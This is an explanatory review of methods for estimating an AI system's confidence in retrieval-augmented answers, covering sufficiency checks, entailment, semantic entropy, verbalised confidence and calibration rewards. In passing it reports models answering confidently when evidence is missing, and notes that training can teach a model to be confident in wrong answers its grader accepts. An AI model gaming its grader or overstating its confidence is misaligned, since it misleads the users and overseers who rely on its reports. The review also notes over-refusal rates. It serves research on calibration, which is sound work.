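Checking whether someone could answer the question from the retrieved passages is more useful than checking whether the passages are on topic. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced this test in *Sufficient Context*. Context is sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to name Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, since this indicates Paris, France.

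The definition of sufficient context deliberately doesn't require the answer in the passages to be true, because a running system has no answer key to check it against. An outdated drug label can therefore be sufficient. When a question is ambiguous, the context must distinguish the possible meanings and include an answer for each. If a search for the labetalol dose for an 80-year-old returns both the US and the British label, the context is sufficient only if the passages show which country each dose is for.

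Joren and colleagues automated the test by giving a model the question, the passages and one worked example, and having it label the context. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 cases, which is compatible with a true accuracy of 87% to 96%.

Joren and colleagues found that leading models gave correct answers 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Sometimes the model produced the answer from its training, or used its training to fill a small gap in the context. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had an even chance of being right, and in some cases the rater had made a mistake. A system that declined every question with insufficient context would lose many correct answers, so they recommend combining sufficiency with the model's own confidence.

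Here is how the check changes an estimate, with invented figures. Suppose the context is sufficient for 70% of questions, and the system is right 90% of the time with sufficient context and 40% of the time without it. Overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. Without the check, every answer gets a score of 75%. With it, an answer gets either 90% or 40%, and AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.78. A rater that makes mistakes pulls the two estimates back towards each other:

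| Accuracy of the rater | Score if it finds the context sufficient | Score if it finds the context insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 40% |
| 93% | 88% | 47% |
| 78% | 85% | 60% |

(The last two rows assume that the rater errs equally often in both directions, and that its errors have nothing to do with whether the answer is right.)

The bottom row may be the realistic one. Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) ran the same prompt on a much newer model, GPT-6 Luna. They paired sufficient evidence with near-misses. For the question of when the director of *Parasite* was born, the sufficient set names the director and gives the birth year, while the near-miss replaces the birth year with a fact about the film's awards. The model rated the sufficient set higher in 78.4% of pairs, with ties counted as half.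 For yes-or-no ratings, this figure equals the average of the model's accuracy on sufficient sets and its accuracy on near-misses. A newer model is unlikely to be worse at the task, so the figure is probably lower than 93% because the cases are harder.

Their own scorer, which combines three small models, reached 83.7% and took 37 milliseconds per question. One model checks that some passage covers each part of the question, another looks for text that could be an answer, and the third reads the passages together, because the facts may be spread over several of them. Reading them together matters for *Parasite*, since no single passage links the film to the birth year. This is also a reason for caution about the probe in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which needs less computation but takes the documents one at a time, asking the model whether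 each is sufficient, yes or no.

Telling the model to decline when the evidence falls short is simpler but unreliable. Chen and colleagues gave 12 fairly small open models this instruction, and the models still answered between 40% and 99% of the questions that lacked sufficient evidence. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models, some of them recent, on questions that neither the documents nor the models' training could answer. After one search, the models responded in 56.4% of cases that they lacked the answer. Allowing up to two more searches lowered this to 46.4% and barely improved accuracy on answerable questions. Newer models were no better than older ones.

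Builders should also test a sufficiency check on near-misses. Chen and colleagues found that counting shared words separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly (0.993), but did little better than chance (0.573) when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage. The check also has to run on the text the model receives. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) found that even when the search had retrieved every necessary passage, the system lost the answer for 27% of questions when it packed the passages into the model's limited input.

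### Agreement among independent sources

If several sources give the same dose, it is more likely to be right, but how much more depends on where they got it. Take three invented web pages, each with an 80% chance of giving the right dose, and suppose that any wrong pages all make the same mistake. If the pages are independent and agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} \approx 98.5\%$$

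If two of the three pages copied the third, their agreement adds no evidence and the chance that the answer is correct is still 80%, so a system that counts pages would be far too confident.

Copying is often legitimate. US rules generally require a generic drug's label to match that of the original product, so twenty American labels for labetalol tablets amount to roughly one source. The British label is more informative than another American one because a different regulator approved it. The builder needs to count origins by grouping pages that share long runs of text, a publisher or a cited document. This method will still miss pages paraphrased from others, so it is safer to give agreement among additional pages little weight unless their sources are known to be separate.

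Disagreement between sources is more useful, because at least one of them must be wrong or apply to a different case. Models don't reliably notice it. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models given contradictory evidence relied on one source without checking it against the others. Claude Sonnet 4 caught every contradiction, but it also declined 26% of the time when it should have answered, more than any other model tested.

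The search may miss a contradicting page because similarity favours passages that agree with the query, but a system can search for contradictions separately. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) describes a biomedical system with one search for supporting evidence and another for contradictions. The second collects up to 1,000 results by keyword and keeps only sentences with phrases such as "no evidence of". This filter would miss two labels with different numbers, which is the kind of conflict Banerjee and Usbeck designed their detector to find. They also found that detectors could do well on the standard tests by recognising the style of machine-written contradictions. Their own detector kept 79% to 95% of its advantage over plain similarity when they replaced each query's contribution with an average, so most of that advantage did not depend on the specific query. Builders should therefore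 test such a detector on real documents before relying on it.

### Source date and authority

The wording of a passage often doesn't show that the passage is out of date. Whoever adds a document to the collection has to record its date, its publisher, the country it applies to and any later version that replaces it. The system can then lower the confidence score of an answer based on a replaced guideline or a drug label from the wrong country.

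A document's publication date alone is a crude signal. An old drug label may still be in force, and Google repeated Thomas Germain's invented hot-dog championship one day after he published it. Whether the document still applies matters more than its date, which may be why dates alone gave so little help to the models that Ahmed and colleagues tested.

The builder of a system also knows when its whole document collection ends, so the system can lower its confidence score for any question that may concern something later. Thakur and colleagues built their test from a wiki about the video game *Minecraft*, as it stood in March 2025, and asked about things that the game's makers added afterwards. One was copper horse armour, which gives 4 points of protection, but the wiki pages covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. One model's answer was, correctly, that the context did not contain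 the information. Another's was that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give 0 points. A legal AI system whose collection ends in March could make the same mistake and give an answer that an April statute does not exist.

Authority depends on the question as well as the publisher. The US drug label is the best source for a question asked in Ohio, but the wrong one if the same question is asked in Manchester. For a narrow field, a vetted collection probably works better than scoring the authority of every website, since the experts in the study by Einarsson and colleagues flagged far fewer sources when the system used one. With either method, the builder should use the graded answers to set how much date and authority count. Authority may add little to the score if nearly all the retrieved pages come from respected publishers.

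### Checking each claim against its passage

The signals so far describe the evidence before the model writes an answer. Once it has written one, the system can check whether the retrieved passages support it. For example, if the earlier answer telling a doctor in Ohio to start at 100 mg twice daily and wait 14 days before raising the dose links to the US label, the system can check whether the label supports both the dose and the wait.

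The first step is to split the answer into claims that make sense on their own. This answer contains two, one about the starting dose and one about the wait. Each claim must include its conditions, because "the starting dose is 200 mg" might pass a check against Pfizer's label, whereas "the starting dose for a patient who has not had the injection is 200 mg" should fail.

Next, the system matches each claim with the passages that might support it. It can check only the cited passage, to see whether that passage supports the claim, or all the retrieved passages, to see whether any of them does. The 14-day wait fails against the US label, but it passes a check of all the retrieved passages if they include the British label.

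The last step is to test entailment, meaning whether the claim follows from the passage. A model trained for this takes both as input and outputs a probability. Similarity scores can't replace this test. *AB-RAG* (2026) compared answers with evidence using several similarity measures and found that none worked, because a short answer and a long passage differ too much in length and detail.

Entailment checkers seem to be more reliable when they accept a claim than when they reject one. Joren and colleagues gave an older checker the correct answers to their 115 test questions. Of the contexts it found to support the answer, people had labelled 94% sufficient, but it missed 27% of all the sufficient contexts. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) had a version of GPT-4o with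 web search judge whether individual claims were true. It was right about 90% of the time when it called a claim true, but only about 40% of the time when it called one false or unverifiable. This is surely partly because most claims were true, so wrongly rejecting even a small share of them produced many false alarms. These checkers are now old, and a builder should measure how often a current one is right when it accepts a claim and when it rejects one. But a failed check is better treated as a reason to recheck the claim than as proof of an error.

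An average over claims can also hide whether the most important claim is supported. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character in a novel was in a coma. The answer has citations for the word "novel" and the book's title, which are trivial points, but none for "three months". The claim that answers the question should therefore have its own score.

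### Unsupported claims that are true, and supported claims that are false

Since many correct claims have no support in the retrieved text, a support score is not yet a probability of being right. Fadeeva and colleagues convert one into the other with a method called FRANQ, which splits the probability that a claim is true into two cases:

$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{supported})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{supported}) + P(\text{unsupported})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{unsupported})$$

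An entailment checker estimates the probability that the retrieved passages support a claim. For long answers, the method then estimates how likely the claim is to be true if it is supported, using the probability the model assigned to the claim's words with the passages in its prompt. If the claim is unsupported, it must have come from the model's memory, so the method recomputes that probability without the passages. With invented figures, a claim that has a 90% chance of being supported, a 95% chance of being true if supported and a 60% chance if unsupported has an overall probability of being true of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 91.5%.

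On short factual questions, FRANQ was usually the best of the methods that Fadeeva and colleagues compared. Long answers were harder, and the main version of FRANQ reached only 0.18 to 0.35 on the claims in them. These figures measure how well a score picks out the answers to reject, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A supporting citation also doesn't prove that the model used the source. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and helped to cause it. To test this, they took short phrases that Command R+, a 2024 model built for retrieval, had already cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to the end of other documents. The model cited previously uncited documents on a related subject for the added phrase in 57% of cases, compared with 12% for random documents. This suggests that the model often matched words to find a citation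 for something it was already going to write. The test is indirect and covers only one model.

For a reader who only wants to check a fact, it may not matter whether the model drew its answer from the cited page or found the page afterwards, since the page supports the answer either way. It matters more when the documents change, because a model that answers from memory and then looks for a matching citation may keep giving last year's dose after the hospital has updated its guideline.

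Geissler and colleagues tried to detect whether an answer draws on the retrieved passages by measuring the model's attention, which is the weight it gives to each part of the preceding text as it writes each word. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the attention each passage received, whether a model judge would accept the answer. Its AUROC was up to 0.77 on the kinds of questions it had trained on, and fell by as much as 16 points on others. A version that also counted attention to the question and the instructions reached 0.82, but the researchers distrust it because it may only have learned that answers to financial questions tend to be wrong. Both versions need access to the model's internal workings, which companies that sell models over the internet rarely provide.

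Checking an answer against its source does not help when the source itself is wrong. Fadeeva and colleagues used a model to insert plausible errors, such as changed dates and names, into half of the retrieved passages. The entailment score alone then identified wrong answers no better than chance (−0.03 on the scale where 1 is perfect). FRANQ reached 0.48 after the researchers changed it to also use the model's own knowledge when scoring supported claims, so that a claim scored lower if the model would not have made it without the passage.

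A model's answer from memory is a poor check on outdated guidance because the model may have learned the old rule in training. For example, a regulator might lower a starting dose while five websites still give the old one, all copied from the same withdrawn leaflet. The retrieved text would be sufficient to answer the question, the pages would agree, the passage would support the claim, and the model would give the same dose without the documents. Only a record that the leaflet has been withdrawn, or a search that finds its replacement, would lower the confidence score.

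## Signals from the model's own assessment

Once a model has answered "100 mg twice daily", the builder can also get evidence about the answer from the model itself. The four common methods are to read the probabilities the model gave to its words, to ask it whether the answer is true, to ask the question several more times and compare the answers, and to have it state its confidence. These methods differ in how much computation and what access to the model they need. If the model learned the wrong dose in training, all four may indicate high confidence in it. Most of the studies tested models without documents, and retrieved text can change all four signals.

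### Token probabilities

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before generating each one, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Saving the probabilities of the chosen tokens takes almost no extra computation, but the builder has to run the model on its own computers or use a supplier that returns the probabilities, which some don't.

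Each probability applies to one wording, so it can understate the model's confidence in an answer that can be worded several ways. Suppose a model always gives the same labetalol dose, but writes it as "100 mg twice daily" six times in ten and "100 mg b.d." four times in ten. The first wording gets a probability of about 60%, although the probability of the dose itself is 100%.

How closely the probabilities match accuracy depends on the model's training. A model first learns to predict text, which it does best when its probabilities are accurate. The later training that turns it into an assistant has other goals. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints an OpenAI test in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage, but less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and the ones that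 earn a high reward are strengthened.

Token probabilities also tend to be inflated when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model states it, so the answer's tokens get high probabilities whether it is right or wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found this in a small Qwen model answering questions that combine facts from several paragraphs. The average probability of the answer's tokens was very poorly calibrated (ECE 0.36), but it had the highest AUROC (0.72) of all the methods they compared on those questions. Token probabilities are therefore worth saving even when they are badly inflated, because relabelling can fix scores that are too high.

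### Asking the model whether its answer is true

The builder can give the question and the finished answer back to the model, ask whether the answer is true, and use the probability the model assigns to the word "true" as the confidence score. Researchers call this P(True). It takes one more short call to the model. If the supplier hides token probabilities, the builder can ask the model for a numerical confidence score instead.

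P(True) should depend less on wording, since "100 mg b.d." is as true as "100 mg twice daily". The model also evaluates the whole answer, which did not exist when it generated the first word. However, it evaluates the answer using the same knowledge that produced it.

### Sampling several answers and comparing their meanings

A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If these differ in meaning, the model probably doesn't know. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, turns the disagreement into a number. The system samples several answers and groups those that mean the same, usually by testing whether each one follows from the other. It then computes

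$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the samples in group *k*. (A version for models with visible token probabilities weights each sample by its probability instead of counting it once.)

Suppose that, of ten sampled answers to the labetalol question, seven give 100 mg twice daily in various wordings, two give 200 mg and one gives 50 mg. Then

$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

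The result is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats. Ten with the same meaning give 0, even if they all repeat the same error, such as the 200 mg dose that Pfizer's label lists only for patients coming off the injection.

A zero can also occur by chance. A model that gives a different answer one time in ten will produce ten matching samples about 35% of the time, and three matching samples about 73% of the time.

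Semantic entropy also describes the question more than the answer. In the example, it is 0.80 whether the user sees the 100 mg answer, which seven samples support, or the 50 mg answer, which one supports. The share of samples that agree with the displayed answer distinguishes the two, at 70% and 10%, and is simpler to compute.

The method works with any model that accepts text and returns text, but it is expensive. Ten samples cost about ten times as much to write as one, and comparing every pair of them takes 45 comparisons. (The search only has to run once.)

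### Verbalised confidence, compared with the alternatives

The easiest method is to ask the model to state a numerical confidence with its answer. This adds a few tokens to the response and needs no special access to the model. It did surprisingly well in a test from September 2026, even though nothing forces the number to reflect anything.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same trivia questions. Each model gave an answer and a confidence in one response. A second call asked for P(True) as a number, and three more calls repeated the original question to see how many of the new answers matched the first. After the researchers corrected the grading, 99 questions remained. DeepSeek got nine of them wrong, and Sonnet got eight wrong.

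| Signal | DeepSeek AUROC | DeepSeek ECE | Sonnet AUROC | Sonnet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| P(True) | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement with three samples | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |
| Average of verbalised confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.032 | 0.926 | 0.075 |

Of the single signals, verbalised confidence ranked DeepSeek's answers best, and P(True) ranked Sonnet's best. DeepSeek's P(True) was much too low, averaging 78% when 91% of its answers were right. Averaging verbalised confidence with agreement seemed to help DeepSeek and hurt Sonnet. With so few wrong answers, though, most of these differences could be due to chance.

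Agreement's poor result is harder to attribute to chance, but the design explains part of it. Three samples allow only four possible scores, so many right and wrong answers tie. The program that checked for agreement also compared wording. It had marked "Hazell" wrong because the reference answer was "James Hazell", so it probably missed some real agreement too. The test is therefore weak evidence about semantic entropy, which compares meanings. But no method of comparing answers can catch an error that every sample repeats. All three extra samples agreed with four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight.

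The researchers then kept each question and answer fixed and asked about the answer in two other ways. One prompt asked for the chance that the answer was correct, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other for the chance that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from one. The scores differed from the original P(True) by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. A system that showed only answers scoring at least 0.8 would have changed its decision on 4% to 9% of them. Some of the change in Sonnet's scores may be due to random sampling, which the researchers could not switch off. Still, a builder should settle the wording of the confidence prompt before collecting graded answers, and measure again after changing it.

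The good results may not carry over to smaller models or harder questions. In Damani and colleagues' study, the Qwen model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers for privacy should therefore test the model's stated confidence before relying on it.

Confidence in single claims is less well tested. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write five claims about each of 20 people and give its confidence in each claim. Wikipedia supported 83 claims, contradicted five and did not settle the other 12. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones, and one contradicted claim had a confidence of at least 90%. Five contradicted claims are too few for a firm conclusion, but a reader who saw 83% beside a sentence would be unlikely to suspect that it was false.

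### Probes of the model's internal activity

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple program that uses these numbers to predict whether the model's answer is right. Running a probe takes almost no compute, but the builder needs a set of graded answers to train it on and access to the activations, which in practice means using a model with downloadable weights.

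Damani and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of only 0.55 on the kind of questions it was trained on and 0.53 on other kinds. A second full-sized model they trained for the same job did better, at 0.66 and 0.58, but running two models takes far more compute. Probes have been more useful for studying the effects of a model's internal confidence.

### How confidence affects whether a model answers

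A model may contain information about its own uncertainty that does not affect its behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether this information affects behaviour in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as multiple choice with four options, and recorded the probability it gave its chosen option, corrected using separate questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline.

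GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the time, and its earlier confidence predicted when it would decline. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline. Confidence influenced this choice roughly ten times as much as the question's difficulty or subject, or how easily a search could find relevant material.

To show that a model's confidence affects whether it declines to answer, researchers changed the confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B, a model with downloadable weights. They averaged Gemma's activations over 25 questions on which it was confident, then subtracted the average over 25 on which it was not. The difference is a direction in the activations that runs from low to high confidence. On 500 other questions, they shifted the activations along this direction as Gemma processed each question. Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions with the strongest shift towards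 low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

This is good evidence that something like confidence controls the decision. But the direction could also contain a tendency to choose or avoid the option to decline regardless of confidence, because the researchers defined a confident case as one where the model's best answer was far ahead of that option. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to changes in confidence and a quarter to changes in how readily the model declines at a given confidence.

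Giving GPT-4o a fifth option, to decline to answer, achieved little. Without it, the model got 637 of the 1,000 questions right and 363 wrong. With it, the model got 300 right and 134 wrong, so it lost 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones. Using the model's token probabilities to decide which questions to answer could have worked better. The probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, and if that held for these questions, answering only the 434 with the highest probabilities would have produced at most about 80 wrong answers.

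GPT-4o did not follow explicit thresholds closely. When told to answer only if it was more than 46% sure, it still declined about half the time at 80% confidence. Gemma hardly ever declined under the same instruction until the researchers reworded it. A developer who wants a particular threshold is therefore better off computing a confidence score and applying the threshold in the system's code.

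Kumaran and colleagues also asked the four models they analysed for a verbal rating of each answer. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did, but they still helped to predict when a model would decline to answer. The two signals were only loosely related, so each may contain information the other lacks. This is a reason to record both and use graded answers to set their weights, since a fixed average may not help.

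### Why training can reward guessing

A test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know" rewards guessing. A model with a 10% chance of being right scores an average of 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks worked this way. The tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know".

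Developers use accuracy scores to choose between models and training methods, which can favour models that guess instead of declining to answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

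One study tested a simple way to reduce wrong answers on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and the system declined to answer if they were not. Every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

An alternative is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and the chance of being right is *p*, answering scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is better than declining, which scores 0, only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. The researchers recommend stating the penalty in the question so that a model can decide whether to guess or decline. With the scoring stated, GPT-5-mini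 became the more accurate of the two.

The incentive follows from simple arithmetic, but how much of today's overconfidence it causes is less clear. Damani and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained the Qwen model with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Afterwards it answered 63% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37, exactly what a model would get by claiming 100% confidence every time. The AUROC of 0.50 is also consistent with the model claiming the same confidence for every answer.

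### A reward that makes honest confidence pay

The remedy that they tested is to subtract a Brier term from the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[R] &= p\,[1-(1-q)^2] + (1-p)\,[-q^2] \\
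&= 2pq - q^2 \\
&= p^2 - (q-p)^2
\end{aligned}$$

The last term penalizes any gap between the stated confidence *q* and the true chance *p* of being right, so the model does best by setting *q* equal to *p*. Its average reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. The ordinary reward averages 0.60 in both cases.

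Not every penalty for bad confidence has this property. If the score used only the Brier term, without the point for a right answer, a model could earn the maximum by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. The logarithmic score, another standard measure of forecasts, has the same problem even with the point included. A model that had a 50% chance of being right and reported 50% confidence would average −0.19, while one that gave a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0.

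In the experiment, the Brier reward cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy stayed almost the same at 62.1%. Each training question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers had removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the cases and both in another third, so the model practised on the kind of incomplete evidence that a poor search returns. They also had it analyse its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence as a number. Without this analysis the ECE was 0.09, still far below the 0.34 of the ordinarily trained model with the analysis, so the reward accounted for most of the improvement.

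The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, the average ECE was 0.21, a large gain over the 0.46 after ordinary training, but a label that is off by 21 points on average is not fit to show to a patient. The proof also assumes that the grading is right. If the grader makes mistakes, the best *q* is the chance that the grader will accept the answer, and a model could learn to be confident in wrong answers that the grader tends to accept.

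*RL-ARC* (October 2026) uses the same combination of correctness and Brier score in its reward but also draws on the confidence that a model states during its reasoning.

### What hallucination rankings measure

A public ranking can look like a shortcut to choosing a model with good confidence. The best-known candidate is probably AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions in six fields, including health and law. The models had no documents or search tools, and the instructions told them to answer only if confident. With *c* right answers and *i* wrong ones among *N* questions, the two main measures besides accuracy are

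$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{N}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{N-c}$$

When the test came out in November 2025, the best of 36 models had a net score of 4.8. Only three scored above zero, so a model that declined every question, and therefore scored zero, would have come fourth.

The current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), drops questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, with 8%.

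A tiny model can do so well because the hallucination rate leaves out right answers. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't know. For example, two models might each give five wrong answers to 100 questions. If the first gets 90 right and declines five, its hallucination rate is 50%. If the second gets ten right and declines 85, its rate is about 6%. But the first model's answers are right about 95% of the time, compared with about 67% for the second.

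The same effect appears in Fable's figures. Its accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get right, so its hallucination rate must be above 50%, even though close to nine in ten of the answers it attempted were right.

Neither measure involves a stated probability, so the ranking can't show whether a model is calibrated or replace a calibration test on the builder's own questions. The results of such a test may not stay valid for long. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A builder who had tuned a confidence score on the older model would have to measure it again after switching.

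## How retrieved text distorts the model's confidence

Most of the self-assessment tests described so far gave the model no documents. Adding documents usually makes a model more accurate and more confident. If accuracy rises more than confidence, calibration improves, though the model may also be more confident in its remaining mistakes. If the documents are poor, confidence can rise with no gain in accuracy.

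### Irrelevant and contradictory passages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested four small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters). For each question, they gave the model three Wikipedia passages from an ordinary search and asked for an answer and how confident it was. Averaged over four sets of questions, expected calibration error (ECE) was above 0.4 for every model. On one set, which has only yes-or-no questions, it was between 0.17 and 0.27, probably because even a guess is right half the time.

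The models might have been just as overconfident without any passages, so these figures alone do not show that retrieval caused the overconfidence. The researchers therefore ran a controlled test on two of the models. In the baseline, the model received one passage that supported the right answer. In the other conditions, it received the same passage plus two that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to be unhelpful. These supported a wrong answer, covered the subject without answering the question, or were irrelevant.

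Contradictory passages raised ECE the most. The models gave one answer with about the same stated confidence as before, but were wrong more often. Irrelevant passages made the models more confident, even though they contained no evidence. They also reduced discrimination almost as much as contradictory ones did. Llama's AUROC fell by 8.6% with irrelevant passages and by 9.1% with contradictory ones. A system built on such a model could retrieve both the American and the British label for labetalol and give a dose as confidently as if it had found only one.

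Results from medicine are more mixed. In *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024) gave nine models 2,206 multiple-choice medical questions and measured confidence from the probabilities the models gave the options. Each model answered with no document, with an explanation that supported the right option, and with three documents from unrelated questions. The table shows results for four of the models, with the documents placed before the question. The error is a version of ECE that uses bins with equal numbers of answers.

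| Model | No document: accuracy / error | Supporting explanation: accuracy / error | Three irrelevant documents: accuracy / error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | 52% / 6 points | 86% / 10 points | 52% / 34 points |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 60% / 4 points | 90% / 9 points | 46% / 20 points |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 38% / 2 points | 73% / 22 points | 32% / 7 points |
| PMC-Llama (13B) | 38% / 16 points | 33% / 5 points | 27% / 4 points |

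The clearest case is Phi-3.5, whose accuracy did not change with irrelevant documents but whose probabilities rose so much that its calibration error grew sixfold. Llama 2 became underconfident when given a supporting explanation, because its accuracy rose much more than its probabilities. PMC-Llama looks well calibrated with irrelevant documents only because its accuracy and probabilities both fell to about the level of guessing.

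Ozaki and colleagues report that Phi and Qwen were worse calibrated with irrelevant documents than with useful ones. This is harmful in a confidence indicator, because users most need a warning when the search has failed, though the researchers count it in the models' favour because it suggests that they can distinguish the two kinds of document. Some of the variation may also come from the prompts. Llama 3.1 70B answered 59% of the four-option questions correctly without documents but only 21% with them, which is worse than guessing, even when the document explained the right answer.

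### How uncertainty should change when a document arrives

Besides stated confidence and option probabilities, retrieved text affects other uncertainty scores. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) studied seven methods that use token probabilities or compare sampled answers, including semantic entropy. They proposed five rules, or axioms, for how an uncertainty score should change when the model receives a document. They used the name of Manchester United's stadium as an example, with Old Trafford as the correct answer and Wembley as an incorrect one.

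| Answer without document | Answer with document | Document supports | Uncertainty should | Existing methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Fall | Comply |
| Wembley | Wembley | Old Trafford | Rise | Break the rule |
| Wembley | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Fall | Comply |
| Old Trafford | Wembley | Old Trafford | Rise | Break the rule |
| Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Neither | Stay the same | Mostly break the rule |

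The methods comply where uncertainty should fall because it falls almost every time the model receives a document. On one set of questions, the average semantic entropy of Llama 2's answers fell from 4.10 to 3.38 when the model kept a wrong answer, and from 4.19 to 3.41 when it abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. (In this test the researchers assumed that the document supported the right answer, which an ordinary search can't ensure. A version that checked the documents themselves gave similar results.)

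Much of the fall in uncertainty can come from the mere presence of a document. Mistral 7B's average semantic entropy was 5.66 with no document, 3.73 with an irrelevant one and 3.26 with one that contained the answer. The irrelevant document produced about 80% of the reduction that the useful one did, compared with about 30% for Llama 2. When Llama 2 kept its answer, an irrelevant document slightly raised its uncertainty, so the overall fall must have come from questions where the document changed the answer. The model apparently picked up something from the text and repeated it consistently, which counts as confidence under a method based on agreement.

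The proposed correction multiplies the uncertainty *U* by a factor that depends on the document:

$$U_{\text{corrected}} = (k_4 - \alpha)\,U, \qquad \alpha = k_1 E + k_2 S_1 + k_3 S_2$$

Here *E* measures whether the model's answers with and without the document agree. $S_1$ measures how well the document supports the answer given without it, and $S_2$ measures how well it supports the answer given with it. All three run from 0 to 1. The most successful version measures support with MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, and sets $k_1$ to $k_4$ at 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20. If the model answers "Old Trafford" both times and the document supports that answer, the factor is 0.20. If it answers "Wembley" both times and the document contradicts that answer, the factor is 1.15.

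With this correction, the AUROC of Llama 2's semantic entropy rose from 0.64 to 0.72 on one set of questions and from 0.67 to 0.76 on another. But nearly all the weight is on $S_2$, so the correction mainly checks whether the document supports the answer. It does little for the persistent wrong answers. Multiplying their average of 3.38 by 1.15 gives 3.89, which is still below the 4.10 they had before the document was added.

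The rules also assume the document is true and does not contradict itself. In the earlier example of the withdrawn leaflet, where the model gives the same outdated dose from memory, the correction would cut the uncertainty by 80%.

### Searching the web and running code

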